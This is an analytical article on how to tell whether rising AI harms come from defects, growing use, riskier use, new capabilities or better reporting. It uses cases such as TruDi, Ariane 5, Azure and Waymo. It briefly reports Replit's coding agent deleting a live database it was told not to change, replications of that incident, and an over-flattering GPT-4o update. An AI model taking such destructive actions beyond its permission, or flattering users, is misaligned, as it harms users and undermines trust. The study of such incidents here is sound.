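# Attributing AI incidents to defects, increased use or new capabilities

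## Defects, exposure and the other explanations for a rise in harm

Incident attribution means finding out why an AI system harmed someone, and why harms of that kind have become more or less common. It is hardest when harms become more frequent after a developer has updated a system, released it to many more people or given it a new function. The system may have a defect, or more people may be using it at the same risk per use. Several other explanations would raise the incident count in much the same way. The remedy depends on the cause. Engineers can repair a defect, but if the risk per use has stayed constant, someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable at the new scale.

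The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the device's software would now use machine learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury in those three years and has received at least 100 since the change, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The later reports cover about four years, so the rate rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Two patients who suffered strokes are suing Acclarent, which denies their allegations and says that it only distributed the device. The present owner, Integra LifeSciences, says that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to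 any injury. Reuters gives no figure for the number of operations in either period. For growth in use alone to account for the rise, surgeons would have had to use the device more than nine times as often after the change as before it, which is a large increase but a possible one for a young product.

### Six explanations

A defect is a fault in a system's design, code, training, configuration or safeguards that makes it less safe than its makers intended or than it should be. Courts apply narrower tests. A new defect comes from a change to the system, such as an update that breaks a working filter. A latent defect already existed but caused no visible harm until use or conditions changed.

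Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven, conversations held or runs of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own). The rate of harm is the number of harms divided by exposure. If that rate stays constant, harms grow in proportion to exposure. Harm can also rise if the use mix, the proportions of safer and riskier uses, shifts towards riskier ones. Capability expansion means that a system gains the ability or permission to do things it could not do before. The reporting share is the fraction of harms that somebody notices and records. When it rises, the recorded count goes up even if the actual number of harms stays the same.

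Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | Recorded count | Rate of harm | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defect | Rises after the change, in the versions that contain the fault | Rises, even in uses that have stayed the same | Often new, or a sudden excess of a familiar kind |
| Latent defect newly reached | Rises from near zero once the triggering conditions appear | Rises on average; under the triggering conditions it was always high | Usually new, and found only under those conditions |
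| More exposure | Rises in proportion to use | Stays flat | The same kinds in the same proportions, with rare ones turning up for the first time |
| Riskier use mix | Rises faster than use | Rises on average; stays flat within each type of use | Shifts towards the harms typical of the riskier uses |
| Capability expansion | Rises as people take up the new ability | Rises, or has no earlier value to compare | Harms that the system could not have caused before |
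| Higher reporting share | Rises while actual harm stays level | Stays flat, though recorded harms per use go up | More mild or ambiguous cases, and old ones that surface late |

The last column is not decisive. If a harm occurs once in every ten million uses, a system has about a one-in-ten chance of having produced a case after one million uses, and should have produced about ten cases after 100 million. The first appearance of a harm after a period of growth is therefore weak evidence of a new defect. In the TruDi reports, most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. A navigation device without machine learning could make the same mistake, and Acclarent has described the added software as identifying anatomy and calculating a path between two points that the surgeon picks. The kind of harm therefore does not show that the new feature caused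 it, although a software change can disrupt an existing function.

The explanations also overlap. If a developer adds a new function to a system but leaves out a necessary safeguard, the resulting harms come from both capability expansion and a defect. Growth in use can trigger latent defects by bringing people with other languages, longer conversations or stranger requests. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists four possible explanations for a doubled incident count: systems fail more often, reporting has improved, detection is better, or deployment has doubled. The list is useful to a regulator, but "systems fail more often" covers at least four different situations, and an engineer would respond differently to each.

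### The arithmetic of a count

Three quantities multiply to give any count of recorded harms:

recorded harms = exposure × rate of harm × reporting share

The identity follows from the definitions, provided that nobody has recorded the same harm twice. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors and says that raw incident counts do not separate them.

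Suppose that people hold one million conversations with a chatbot in one year and two million in the next, and that recorded harms rise from 30 to 90. Recorded harms have tripled while use has doubled, so recorded harms per conversation have risen by half. Suppose also that the share of harms that were recorded rose from 10% to 12%. Then there were 300 actual harms in the first year and 750 in the second, or 300 and 375 per million conversations. The system became a quarter more dangerous per conversation, a much smaller increase than the tripling in recorded harms. Dividing the growth in recorded harms by the growth in use times the growth in the share recorded gives the same result: 3 / (2 × 1.2) = 1.25.

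There were 450 more harms in the second year than in the first. The additional million conversations would have produced 300 of them at the old rate, and the higher rate would have produced 75 in the original million. The remaining 75 occurred only because both use and the rate of harm rose, so there is no arithmetical way to assign them to one cause. A claim such as "two thirds of the increase came from growth" therefore always depends on a convention for how to count these 75.

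The result is also sensitive to small changes in the reporting share. If the share had risen from 10% to 15%, the rate would not have changed, since 3 / (2 × 1.5) = 1. At 20% the factor would be 0.75, and the system would have become safer while its recorded harms tripled. Only the proportional change in the share matters, so a move from 50% to 60% has the same effect as one from 10% to 12%. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods, because a bias that stays the same in both cancels out. They add a rule of thumb that the change has to be at least as large as the uncertainty around it. A rise of a quarter would not meet that standard if investigators knew exposure only to within a factor of 1.5, the uncertainty the researchers assign to exposure in their own case study.

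The reporting share is usually the hardest of the three factors to pin down. According to Mengesha and colleagues, someone must detect the harm, recognise an AI failure behind it, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. A database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. The shares of cases that survive these six stages multiply. If 68% survive each stage, about 10% reach the database; if 70% do, about 12% reach it. So a two-point improvement at each stage, which nobody would notice at any single one, is enough to produce the rise in the example above. Press attention probably affects several stages at once, since it prompts victims to suspect the AI and journalists to look for more victims. Human attention matters inside companies too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield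 and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The share of incidents that get reported can also fall. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that researchers found at least 12,000 adverse events missing from the FDA's count because the agency had allowed some companies to file incomplete, inaccurate and late information. When reports are missing, a steady count can hide a growing problem. Duplicates can inflate the count, as Reuters notes that the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event.

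### When the average moves and the risks do not

The rate of harm in the identity is an average over all uses of a system, so it can change even when the risk of each type of use stays the same. Suppose people use a chatbot only to draft letters, which leads to one harm per million uses, and to ask about medication, which leads to 20. If medication questions make up 10% of uses, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 harms per million uses. If their share grows to 30%, the average more than doubles to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7, although neither risk has changed.

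It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss a real defect. Suppose a defect in an update doubles both risks, to 2 and 40 harms per million uses, while medication questions happen to fall from 10% to about 2.4% of use. The average stays at 2.9, even though every type of use has become twice as dangerous. Counting harms and uses separately for each type of use protects against both errors, but it requires the developer to know what its users are doing. Even then, the developer may be responsible for a shift in the mix. A company that advertises a general chatbot as a health adviser has caused the shift, and a system that does harm 20 times per million uses in a field where its makers expected people to use it may have a defect for that purpose.

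Mengesha and colleagues estimated that total harm from one kind of chatbot conversation rose while the rate of harm fell. They studied US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted those with a reply that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that there were about 4 million of these conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with a bad reply, and about 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with a bad reply. Conversations tripled while those with a bad reply grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the rate fell to a little over half its earlier level.

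The fall in the rate should be treated with some caution because the researchers had no direct count of bad replies. They took the share of undesired answers from OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT (roughly 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year) and applied it to every chatbot. The improvement is therefore an input to the calculation, and the result is that growth in use outpaced it. The method also treats all conversations alike regardless of the user's age, although companion apps with fictional characters are popular with teenagers and may carry quite different risks. The researchers' model gives a probability of about 59% that use was growing while harm per use was falling, and of about 10% that both were growing.

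With good data, investigators can use the identity to remove only the effects of exposure and reporting from a count. A new defect, a latent defect, a riskier mix and an expanded capability all affect the rate of harm, so investigators have to examine the system itself to tell them apart.

### What explains the harm and what explains the increase

Suppose a program has an unchanging fault that injures someone once in every 100,000 uses. If use grows from one million to three million a year, injuries grow from 10 to 30. The fault causes all 30 injuries, because nobody would be injured without it, however much use grows. But growth in use explains the rise from 10 to 30, because the risk per use stays the same.

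This is why "defect or exposure" is often a false choice. The defect explanation compares what happened with the same year without the fault, while the exposure explanation compares it with the same fault at last year's volume. A developer who shows that the rate of harm stayed flat has shown that the system did not get worse, but it may have been unsafe from the first day. Nor does finding a fault behind every incident explain why incidents became more frequent. Repairing the fault would prevent 30 injuries a year and returning to the old volume would prevent 20, so the repair is the better remedy even though growth explains the whole increase.

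The TruDi dispute raises both questions. One of the stroke patients claims in her suit that the device was arguably safer before the AI changes, which is a claim about an increase in harm. Whether the device misled the surgeon in her own operation is a separate question, and the evidence for it would be what the screen showed that day. She could be right about her injury even if growth in the number of operations accounted for every additional report, and the software could have made the device worse on average without playing any part in her case. The reports multiplied after the update, which is a reason to examine it but doesn't answer either question.

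The division between defect and exposure is sharper when the defect is latent. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The board of inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4. The guidance computer shut down because a number related to horizontal velocity was too large to convert into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The backup, which ran identical software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The number could not get that high on Ariane 4 flights, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.

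ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) repeats the board's conclusion that specification and design errors in the software caused the loss. The new trajectory explains why the failure came when it did. The fault would have stayed hidden however many more times Ariane 4 flew, so engineers could learn little from a long safe record about conditions outside it. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variable. It also criticised a broader attitude in the programme that software "should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault".

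### What to divide by

Calculating a rate of harm requires a denominator, and for AI systems there are usually several candidates. Santoro argues that driverless cars largely avoid this problem because regulators can count crashes and miles. Hiring software is more typical. Nearly all large US employers use applicant tracking systems, but the number of employers is a poor measure of exposure when nobody knows how many individual decisions the software shaped. Exposure is hard even to define for deliberate harms such as cyberattacks and scams, because attackers do not declare their attempts and failed ones go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

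Santoro sets out three candidate units of exposure in healthcare. The smallest is the model output, meaning every prediction, risk score or flag, whether or not a clinician sees it. Counting outputs captures all of the system's activity, but one hospital stay can generate hundreds of them, and current records do not let anyone trace an injury to a particular one. The second unit is the assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. AI shapes care at this point, and hospitals could count these decisions if their electronic records marked them, but most do not. The third, the patient encounter, is the easiest to estimate from existing data, but it gives equal weight to a visit in which the AI did something trivial and one in which it drove the diagnosis.

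The choice can reverse the finding. In the hypothetical hospital below, an update triples the software's outputs per patient, and clinicians respond to more of its recommendations.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 20 | 36 | |
| Model outputs | 1,000,000 | 3,600,000 | Down by half |
| Assisted decisions | 20,000 | 36,000 | None |
| Patient encounters | 10,000 | 12,000 | Up by half |

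All three results are correct. An engineer who wants to know whether the model makes more errors would start with the rate per output. A patient deciding whether to go to this hospital cares about the rate per encounter, which has got worse. The software's design partly determines the number of outputs, so if investigators divide by outputs, the extra activity that the update created counts as growth in exposure and the update looks like an improvement. It is safer to choose a denominator that the suspected change could not have inflated, or at least to report more than one.

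It also helps to define the denominator before counting. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template for counting how many events of a given kind occur in a given period among a given group of subjects that meet a given opportunity for harm. To fill it in, an analyst has to state whether the subjects are patients, decisions or outputs. Santoro also wants healthcare rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, so that an average cannot hide a group for which the system works badly. He cautions that even a perfect count of bad outcomes per assisted decision would not show whether the AI caused them, because that takes a controlled comparison with care that clinicians gave without it.

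### One incident or many

Explaining a single harm requires a different kind of inquiry from explaining a rise in harm. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish single-incident causal analysis, which reconstructs one event and the technical, organisational and contextual factors behind it, from aggregate analysis, which looks for patterns and trends across many events. To reconstruct an event, investigators need the system's version and permissions, logs of what it did, and a record of the safeguards and approvals around it. Comparing many events requires common definitions, a shared classification and consistent reporting, and calculating rates also requires exposure data.

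The Ariane inquiry board considered the technical causes of the failure established beyond reasonable doubt from one flight, without data on how many flights had succeeded or failed. It had flight telemetry, the memory of the two recovered guidance units and the source code, and the failure happened again when its engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory. AI incidents rarely leave such complete evidence. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to monitor the context that users supplied, and that keeping fuller logs creates privacy problems. Many AI models also give varying answers to the same input, so a single replay is weaker evidence than it was in the Ariane inquiry.

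Aggregate records have the opposite weakness. Reuters counted at least 1,401 FDA reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. These counts do not establish how many events the AI caused, since FDA reports often lack detail and are not designed to determine causes. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a recurring failure, or harm from one model across many separate deployments, should count as one incident or thousands. The identity above requires counting each individual harm, because otherwise a faulty update that hurts 10,000 people would count the same as one that hurts a single person.

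The two methods are strongest together. Suppose that recorded incidents rise from 100 to 300 after a launch, and that investigators reconstruct every case. They find one failure mechanism in 20 of the earlier incidents and 180 of the later ones. Incidents with this mechanism grew by a factor of 9, while those with other causes grew from 80 to 120, a factor of 1.5. The mechanism has therefore become six times as common relative to other causes. The investigators don't need exposure data to make this comparison, because growth in use should have raised both groups by the same factor. The inference fails if the launch drew in users who were more likely to trigger that mechanism, or if newspapers had covered that type of failure and people had become more likely to report it than other types.

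## What the timing of an incident can show

The quickest way to explain a rise in harm is to look for something that changed shortly before it. If a chatbot begins to give dangerous advice the day after its developer updates it, most people will suspect the update. Timing-based inference is concluding that a change caused a harm because the harm followed it. A candidate change is any update, launch or growth in use that came early enough to have caused the harm. The inference assumes that the harm began after the change, that nothing else relevant changed, and that the harm would not have begun anyway. The dates of the change and the harm help to establish only the first of these.

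In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture on occupational illness, Hill (1965) listed nine things to consider before treating an association as causal. Order in time came fourth, after the association's strength, its consistency across studies and its specificity to particular people and diseases. The others were whether more exposure brings more disease, whether causation is plausible, whether it fits the known facts, whether an experiment supports it, and whether a similar cause is already known. Hill thought none of the nine was conclusive or indispensable. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* calls it ironic that the lecture became famous as a checklist. Hill wanted investigators to ask whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. Each premise of an inference from timing leaves room for such an explanation.

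### Testing the premises

If the harm started before an update, the update did not start it. Showing that the update came first proves less, because developers often change a system in response to early signs of trouble. Suppose a company receives a handful of complaints, ships an update meant to stop them, and sees complaints peak the following week. Most of the harm came after the update, even though the complaints began before it. Hill raised the same possibility about diet and disease when he asked "which is the cart and which the horse?" A diet may lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease may lead people to change their diet.

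The premise that nothing else changed is rarely true of a large software service. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that watches for faulty software rollouts in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure's engineers were making more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several in one day. In one case, faults appeared on more than 200 clusters around the time of an operating system update, but they had begun before the update and were caused by defective firmware. An alarm that looked only at the hour after the update would have stopped the update by mistake.

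Whether the harm would have begun anyway depends on how often such harms start without any change, which is a matter of probability.

### How often a change precedes a harm by coincidence

Suppose a developer ships changes on one day in five, at random, and investigators look back three days from the start of a harm. The chance that those days contain no change is 0.8³, or 0.51, so the investigators would find a candidate 49% of the time even if changes had nothing to do with the harm. If a change did cause the harm, they would at best be certain to find a candidate. Finding one is therefore at most about twice as likely if a change is to blame (1 / 0.49 = 2.05), and by Bayes' rule it can multiply the odds that a change is to blame by no more than that. An investigator who initially put the probability that a change was to blame at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should raise it to at most about 34%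 (odds of roughly 1 to 2).

The 34% covers all the changes in the window combined. In about a fifth of cases with at least one candidate, there are two or more, and the 34% has to be divided among them.

The timing of an incident can provide stronger evidence against a recent change being the cause than for it. If one harmful change in ten takes longer than three days to show its effect, then finding no change in the three days before the incident cuts the odds that a change caused it to a tenth of what they were, so a probability of 20% falls to about 2%.

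With a factor of only 2, the result depends mostly on the starting probability. *Error Budgets*, an engineer's blog post, repeats a finding that changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages. Starting from 70%, the calculation gives 83%. In *Incidents*, another engineer's analysis of company outages, changes triggered about a third of the impact on customers, and starting from one third gives 51%. Both starting probabilities come from outages, not from harmful behaviour by AI models. Engineers may also have blamed some of those outages on changes because of their timing, in which case the calculation counts the timing twice.

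Timing is much stronger evidence when coincidence is less likely. If the developer ships a change only once in 100 days, the chance that a random three-day window contains one is 3%. The factor rises to about 34, and a 20% starting probability becomes 89%. But a developer who seldom changes anything also makes fewer changes that could do harm, so 20% may now be too high a starting probability. For a single candidate change, it is more useful to compare the probability that a change of this kind would produce the harm within the window with the probability that the harm would have started in the window regardless.

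Suppose one change in 20 of this kind leads to dangerous advice within three days. If episodes of dangerous advice start for other reasons about once a month, the chance of one starting in any three days is about 10%, so the odds that the change is responsible are 1 to 2. If there were no such episodes in the previous 1,000 days of steady use, that chance is probably below 1%, and the odds are better than 5 to 1. A new kind of harm soon after a change is therefore strong evidence that the change is responsible, as long as use has been steady.

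A narrow predicted delay helps for the same reason. Most catastrophic failures in Azure came within an hour of a rollout, so the real-time part of the monitoring system checks only the hour before and the hour after each deployment. If a cluster receives two changes a day at random times, only about 8% of unrelated faults will have a change in the preceding hour, and the factor is about 12. The slower part examines 30 days, and nearly every fault on a busy cluster will follow some change within that time, so timing alone provides almost no evidence. Li and colleagues also check where the faults occur, since a faulty update should cause trouble on the machines that received it. The predicted delay has to come from knowledge of how the change could do harm. If investigators choose a one-hour window only after seeing a fault 50 minutes after a rollout, they have chosen the window to fit the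 fault.

### How dates mislead

An incident record may give the date of the report instead of the date of the event. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from press coverage. The mean delay between event and report was 170 days. The distribution they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports pulls the mean up. A developer who ships changes on one day in five makes about 34 of them in 170 days. An investigator who mistook the report date for the event date would start with the most recent change, which was made after the incident. The driverless-car incidents declined over the years when counted by report date but rose when counted by event date. Delays also differ between types of harm,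 and the median for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day.

Reporting delays make fixes look more effective than they are. A week after a fix, many of that week's harms are still unreported, so the recorded count drops whether or not the fix worked. Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many recent cases are still missing from the count. If 60% of harms are usually recorded within a month, 30 recorded harms from a month ago imply about 50 actual ones.

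Publicity can make a fall in harm look like a rise. After one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise took its whole fleet off the road, and its collisions in California's official records dropped to nearly zero. But in the press-based series that Abraham and colleagues used, the level of incidents rose over the next six months because coverage had surged. Although the rise was too small to distinguish from chance, the series showed no sign of the suspension.

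When a harm appears long after its cause, a comparison of dates can miss the cause. Hill's example was a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of its roughly 1,000 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates. Another 11 died of nasal cancer, compared with an expected fraction of one. The refinery had altered its operations in 1923, before anyone recognised the hazard, yet the deaths went on for decades, with 48 from lung cancer between 1948 and 1956 against 10 expected. Comparing deaths before and after 1923 would have suggested that the alterations had achieved nothing. But when researchers sorted the men by the year they started work, they found that nobody who joined after 1923 had developed nasal cancer, and that this group had no excess of lung cancer either. If a chatbot does harm gradually over months of conversation,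 investigators should likewise group users by the versions they talked to over those months, rather than by the version running on the day of the crisis.

Latent defects can delay harm in software too. Li and colleagues describe a defect that engineers detected more than 32 hours after deployment, and Microsoft Azure says some take several days to appear. By then, engineers have deployed newer updates, which look like more likely causes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that when several AI agents work in parallel in one run, sorting the log by completion time can make the agent that finished last look responsible for a conflict it did not cause.

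Use often grows around the time of a change because companies promote their launches. It also varies over the working week. Azure's customers may create many more virtual machines on weekdays, so a team that deploys on Monday morning will tend to see failures rise after its update, even if the update did not cause them. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) finds that load-related outages of cloud services tend to start between midday on Wednesday and Thursday evening, and suggests that developers may introduce large code changes earlier in the week. Heavier midweek demand would also fit that timing.

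Regression to the mean misleads people about fixes in particular. Suppose a system causes 10 harms a week on average, with only random variation. About one week in 12 will bring 15 or more. If the developer ships a fix after each bad week, the count will fall from about 16 to 10 on average, even if the fixes do nothing. Similarly, a developer who waits for a quiet week to release an update will usually see more harm afterwards. Abraham and colleagues found that spikes in the driverless-car series faded almost completely within a month. After four incidents in February 2025, their forecast returned at once to the usual level of about 0.8 a month, so a fix shipped that March would probably have looked like a success.

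### Measuring the change against a longer record

An interrupted time series replaces the comparison of two dates with a model of the whole period. The investigator counts harms in many equal intervals before and after the change, measures exposure in each interval, and fits an equation such as

log(expected harms) = log(exposure) + a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the change

where "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and "time since the change" stays at 0 until the change happens. Exposure has no coefficient of its own, so doubling use doubles the expected number of harms. The term b captures any trend in the rate of harm that was already under way, c measures a sudden jump, and d measures a change in the trend. If c is 0.18, the rate jumped by about 20%.

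An interrupted time series that leaves out exposure can show an effect where there is none. If use grows by 10% a week and the rate of harm stays flat, the average weekly count of incidents will be 77% higher in the six weeks after an update than in the six weeks before it. With exposure included, the estimated jump is zero. A long record before the change also protects against regression to the mean, because the new level is compared with the established one rather than with the single bad week that prompted the change. But the method cannot separate the effects of two changes made in the same week, and a sudden improvement in reporting or a shift towards riskier uses will appear as an increase in the rate of harm.

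The method can show little when records are short or sparse. Abraham and colleagues compared incident levels in the six months before and after 17 events in the history of driverless cars. They had expected nine of the events to raise the level and eight to lower it, but only three in each group were followed by the expected change, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The fatal crash of an Uber test car and Uber's decision to suspend testing both happened in March 2018, so the comparison showed the same apparent reduction in incidents for both.

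Change-point detection estimates the date of a change from the data, so the investigator does not have to supply one. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm that divides a series into segments, each with its own average, and adds a break only if the better fit outweighs a fixed penalty. Investigators then check whether any break falls near a candidate change. This keeps them from choosing a date to suit their suspicion, but only if they also set the penalty without looking at the candidates. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues chose the penalty by how well the breaks lined up with known events, so the alignment is not independent evidence. The results also depended on the data source. The algorithm found three breaks in the press-based series and five in California's mandatory collision reports, and only two breaks matched between the two sources.

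A break in a time series shows when something changed but not what. After adjusting the deepfake data for media attention and the availability of tools, Abraham and colleagues found a break in March 2022, a year before raw counts surged. They link it to the release of powerful face-swapping software, but this is an inference from timing.

### Comparison groups and withdrawal

A staggered rollout helps show what would have happened without an update, which a single series cannot do. The developer gives the update to some users or regions first and compares their rate of harm with the rate among those still on the old version over the same days. It repeats the comparison as each new group receives the update. News coverage, holidays and general growth in use affect both groups, so they should not produce a difference between them. If the rate of harm jumps in each group when that group receives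 the update, any other cause would have to follow the same schedule.

The comparison is fair only if the groups are alike. Azure updates its test machines first, then a small pilot, then lightly used regions, then busier ones. That order limits the damage from a bad update, but customers in a quiet region may use the system differently from customers in a busy one. Assigning users at random solves this problem, but changes in rare harms are still hard to detect in a small group. If an unchanged system does harm 20 times per million conversations, a first stage of 500,000 conversations should produce 10 harms on average. An update that raised the rate by half would produce 15 on average, but the unchanged system would reach 15 or more about 8% of the time by chance. With 5 million conversations, the expected numbers are 100 and 150, and the unchanged system would almost never reach 150. Early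 stages of a rollout can therefore catch common failures quickly but miss a rise in a rare, serious one.

A withdrawal test undoes a candidate change to see whether the harm falls. Hill thought such evidence could give the strongest support for causation, for example if fewer workers fall ill after a workshop reduces its dust. The test is weaker in an emergency, because developers usually withdraw an update when complaints peak, and regression to the mean would produce some improvement anyway. Restoring an old version may also undo many other changes. Withdrawal can also stop a harm without removing the defect. The guidance software on the first Ariane 5 would have worked on Ariane 4's slower trajectory, even with the fault still in it.

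Reintroducing an update after withdrawing it makes the test much stronger. In drug safety, doctors may stop a drug, watch a reaction fade, and in some cases give the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. A developer can do the same with an update, ideally on a random schedule. Suppose the update is active in four of eight weeks, chosen at random. There are 70 ways to choose four weeks from eight, so if the update has no effect, the chance that it was active in exactly the four worst weeks is 1 in 70. A news story or seasonal peak is unlikely to follow a random schedule. The method works badly for harms that persist after the update is withdrawn. Where reintroducing the update could kill or seriously injure somebody, the method is unacceptable, and the test has to take place away from real users.

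### Replay and ablation

In a replay, investigators run the same saved inputs through the old and new versions of a system and count the harmful outputs from each. Because the inputs are the same, growth in use, publicity and changes in reporting don't affect the result. Investigators have to run each version many times because the answers vary from run to run.

Choosing inputs because they led to harmful answers can reintroduce regression to the mean. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of answering any given question harmfully. Investigators collect 100 questions that the new version answered harmfully in real use and try them on the old version, which answers about 10 harmfully. The old version seems ten times safer, but if they run the new version again on the same questions, it will also answer about 10 harmfully. A fair replay needs fresh runs of both versions, or a sample of inputs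 chosen without regard to their outcomes.

An incident's timing also has to be compared with changes to the rest of the system. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-service agent for food delivery whose instructions, tools and business rules all change while it is in service. Behaviour that is correct under one configuration may be wrong under the next, so they judge each failure by the policy in force when it happened. They also separate the model's errors from defects in its instructions, its tools or the software around it, because retraining the model would not repair a broken tool.

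Long tasks are harder to replay because an agent's early choices affect everything that follows, and two runs can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) addresses this by keeping the record of a run fixed up to a particular decision, changing only the information available to the model at that point, and comparing what it does next. This isolates the effect on one decision but does not show whether the agent would later have recovered from its mistake.

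Ablation removes one component at a time to measure what each contributes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, applied this idea to published reports about AI agents. They treat each report as a claim that some hazard caused the harm, rebuild the situation offline, and build a matched control that differs only in lacking the hazard. The effect of the hazard is

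τ = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

where "do" means that the experimenters set the condition themselves and did not merely observe it.

One of Wang and colleagues' cases is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database while it was supposed to change nothing. According to the incident report, this happened because the development work and the live website shared a database. They built a version of this case in which the software tests used the live database, and a control in which the tests used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. This is better evidence than the order of events in the original incident, because the task was the same in both conditions.

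Across 108 such reconstructions, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. The headline figure of 89% counts every reconstruction that reproduced the harm at any stage. In the main tests, the hazard had a statistically significant effect in 32 of the 108, and another 23 produced some harm but too little to be sure of an effect. Most of the rest reproduced the harm only later, with older or weaker models or after the researchers had revised the reconstruction. When there are few runs, a failure to reproduce the harm is also weak evidence that the hazard was not the cause. If none of 15 runs causes harm, the true rate could still be about 20%. A clear positive result shows what a hazard can do to agents built on the tested models, but not what happened inside the company's own system, whose logs the researchers did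 not have.

Ablation may need the equivalent of a placebo, because adding or removing anything is itself a change. Wang and colleagues found that a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm in all five models, to 2% in one of them. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%, so the reduction came from the warning's content rather than from the extra text.

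The component can also be a stage of training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) defines the effect of a stage as the difference between the finished model's behaviour and the behaviour it would have had if training had skipped only that stage. Testing this directly means retraining the model, so the paper allows for estimates instead.

Removing components one by one can mislead when they interact. If a new model is harmful only in combination with a new set of instructions, removing either one eliminates all the harm, so each appears to account for 100% of it. If either alone is enough to cause the harm, removing only one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Investigators therefore have to test combinations as well. In 2025, OpenAI suggested that changes which had each looked beneficial might together have made a GPT-4o update too flattering.

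### Ranking the designs

The table lists the designs from weakest to strongest, based on how many rival explanations each can rule out when done well.

| Design | What it adds to the designs above it |
|---|---|
| Comparing two dates | Clears changes that came too late |
| Change-point detection | Excludes a starting date chosen to fit the suspect |
| Interrupted time series with exposure | Excludes growth in use and earlier trends |
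| Single withdrawal | Makes a coincidence at the start of the harm less likely, since a second one would have to end it |
| Staggered rollout in random order | Excludes publicity, seasons and regression to the mean |
| Repeated withdrawal and reintroduction on a random schedule | Tests the effect again within the same group of users |
| Replay on old and new versions | Excludes every change in users, use and reporting |
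| Ablation with matched controls | Identifies the responsible component or combination |

The strongest designs are also the hardest for outsiders to use. A newspaper or regulator can build a time series from public records, but only the developer can stagger a rollout, and replay requires old versions that the developer may have retired. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) considers a regulator without access to the model, who must study an imitation of it. Such a regulator can show that harmful behaviour is systematic but cannot tell independently whether the model or its inputs caused it.

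Replay and ablation can show that a new version is worse, but they also cannot show how much harm it did outside the laboratory, so investigators still need counts and exposure data. The identity for recorded harms combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose recorded harms triple after a launch while use doubles. Investigators draw 100,000 requests from before the launch and 100,000 from after it, and run both sets through both versions. On the earlier requests, the old version gives 400 harmful replies and the new one 480. On the later requests, the old version gives 500 and the new one 600. The new version gives 1.2 times as many harmful replies as the old one on either set, and the later requests produce 1.25 times as many as the earlier ones with either version. Together with the doubling in use, these factors account for the whole rise, since 2 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 3. If recorded harms had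 instead grown sixfold, a factor of 2 would remain. Better reporting could explain it, and so could something that single requests cannot reproduce, such as harm that builds up over many conversations.

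## Waymo's driverless cars: crash rates and passed school buses

Driverless cars offer the best chance of distinguishing a defect from increased use. Any company that tests them on California's public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total mileage once a year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues used this mileage to calculate an incident rate for part of their series of 75 incidents, which is based on press reports. The incidents date from July 2014 to February 2025, but the mileage data cover only December 2020 to November 2024.

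Over those four years the monthly number of incidents hardly changed, with a slope of −0.007 a month. The number per million miles fell by 0.023 a month (p = 0.274), but if the true rate had been constant, chance would have produced a slope at least that far from zero about 27% of the time. Neither trend differs reliably from zero. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.065 to +0.019 for the per-mile slope, so the rate may have risen a little.

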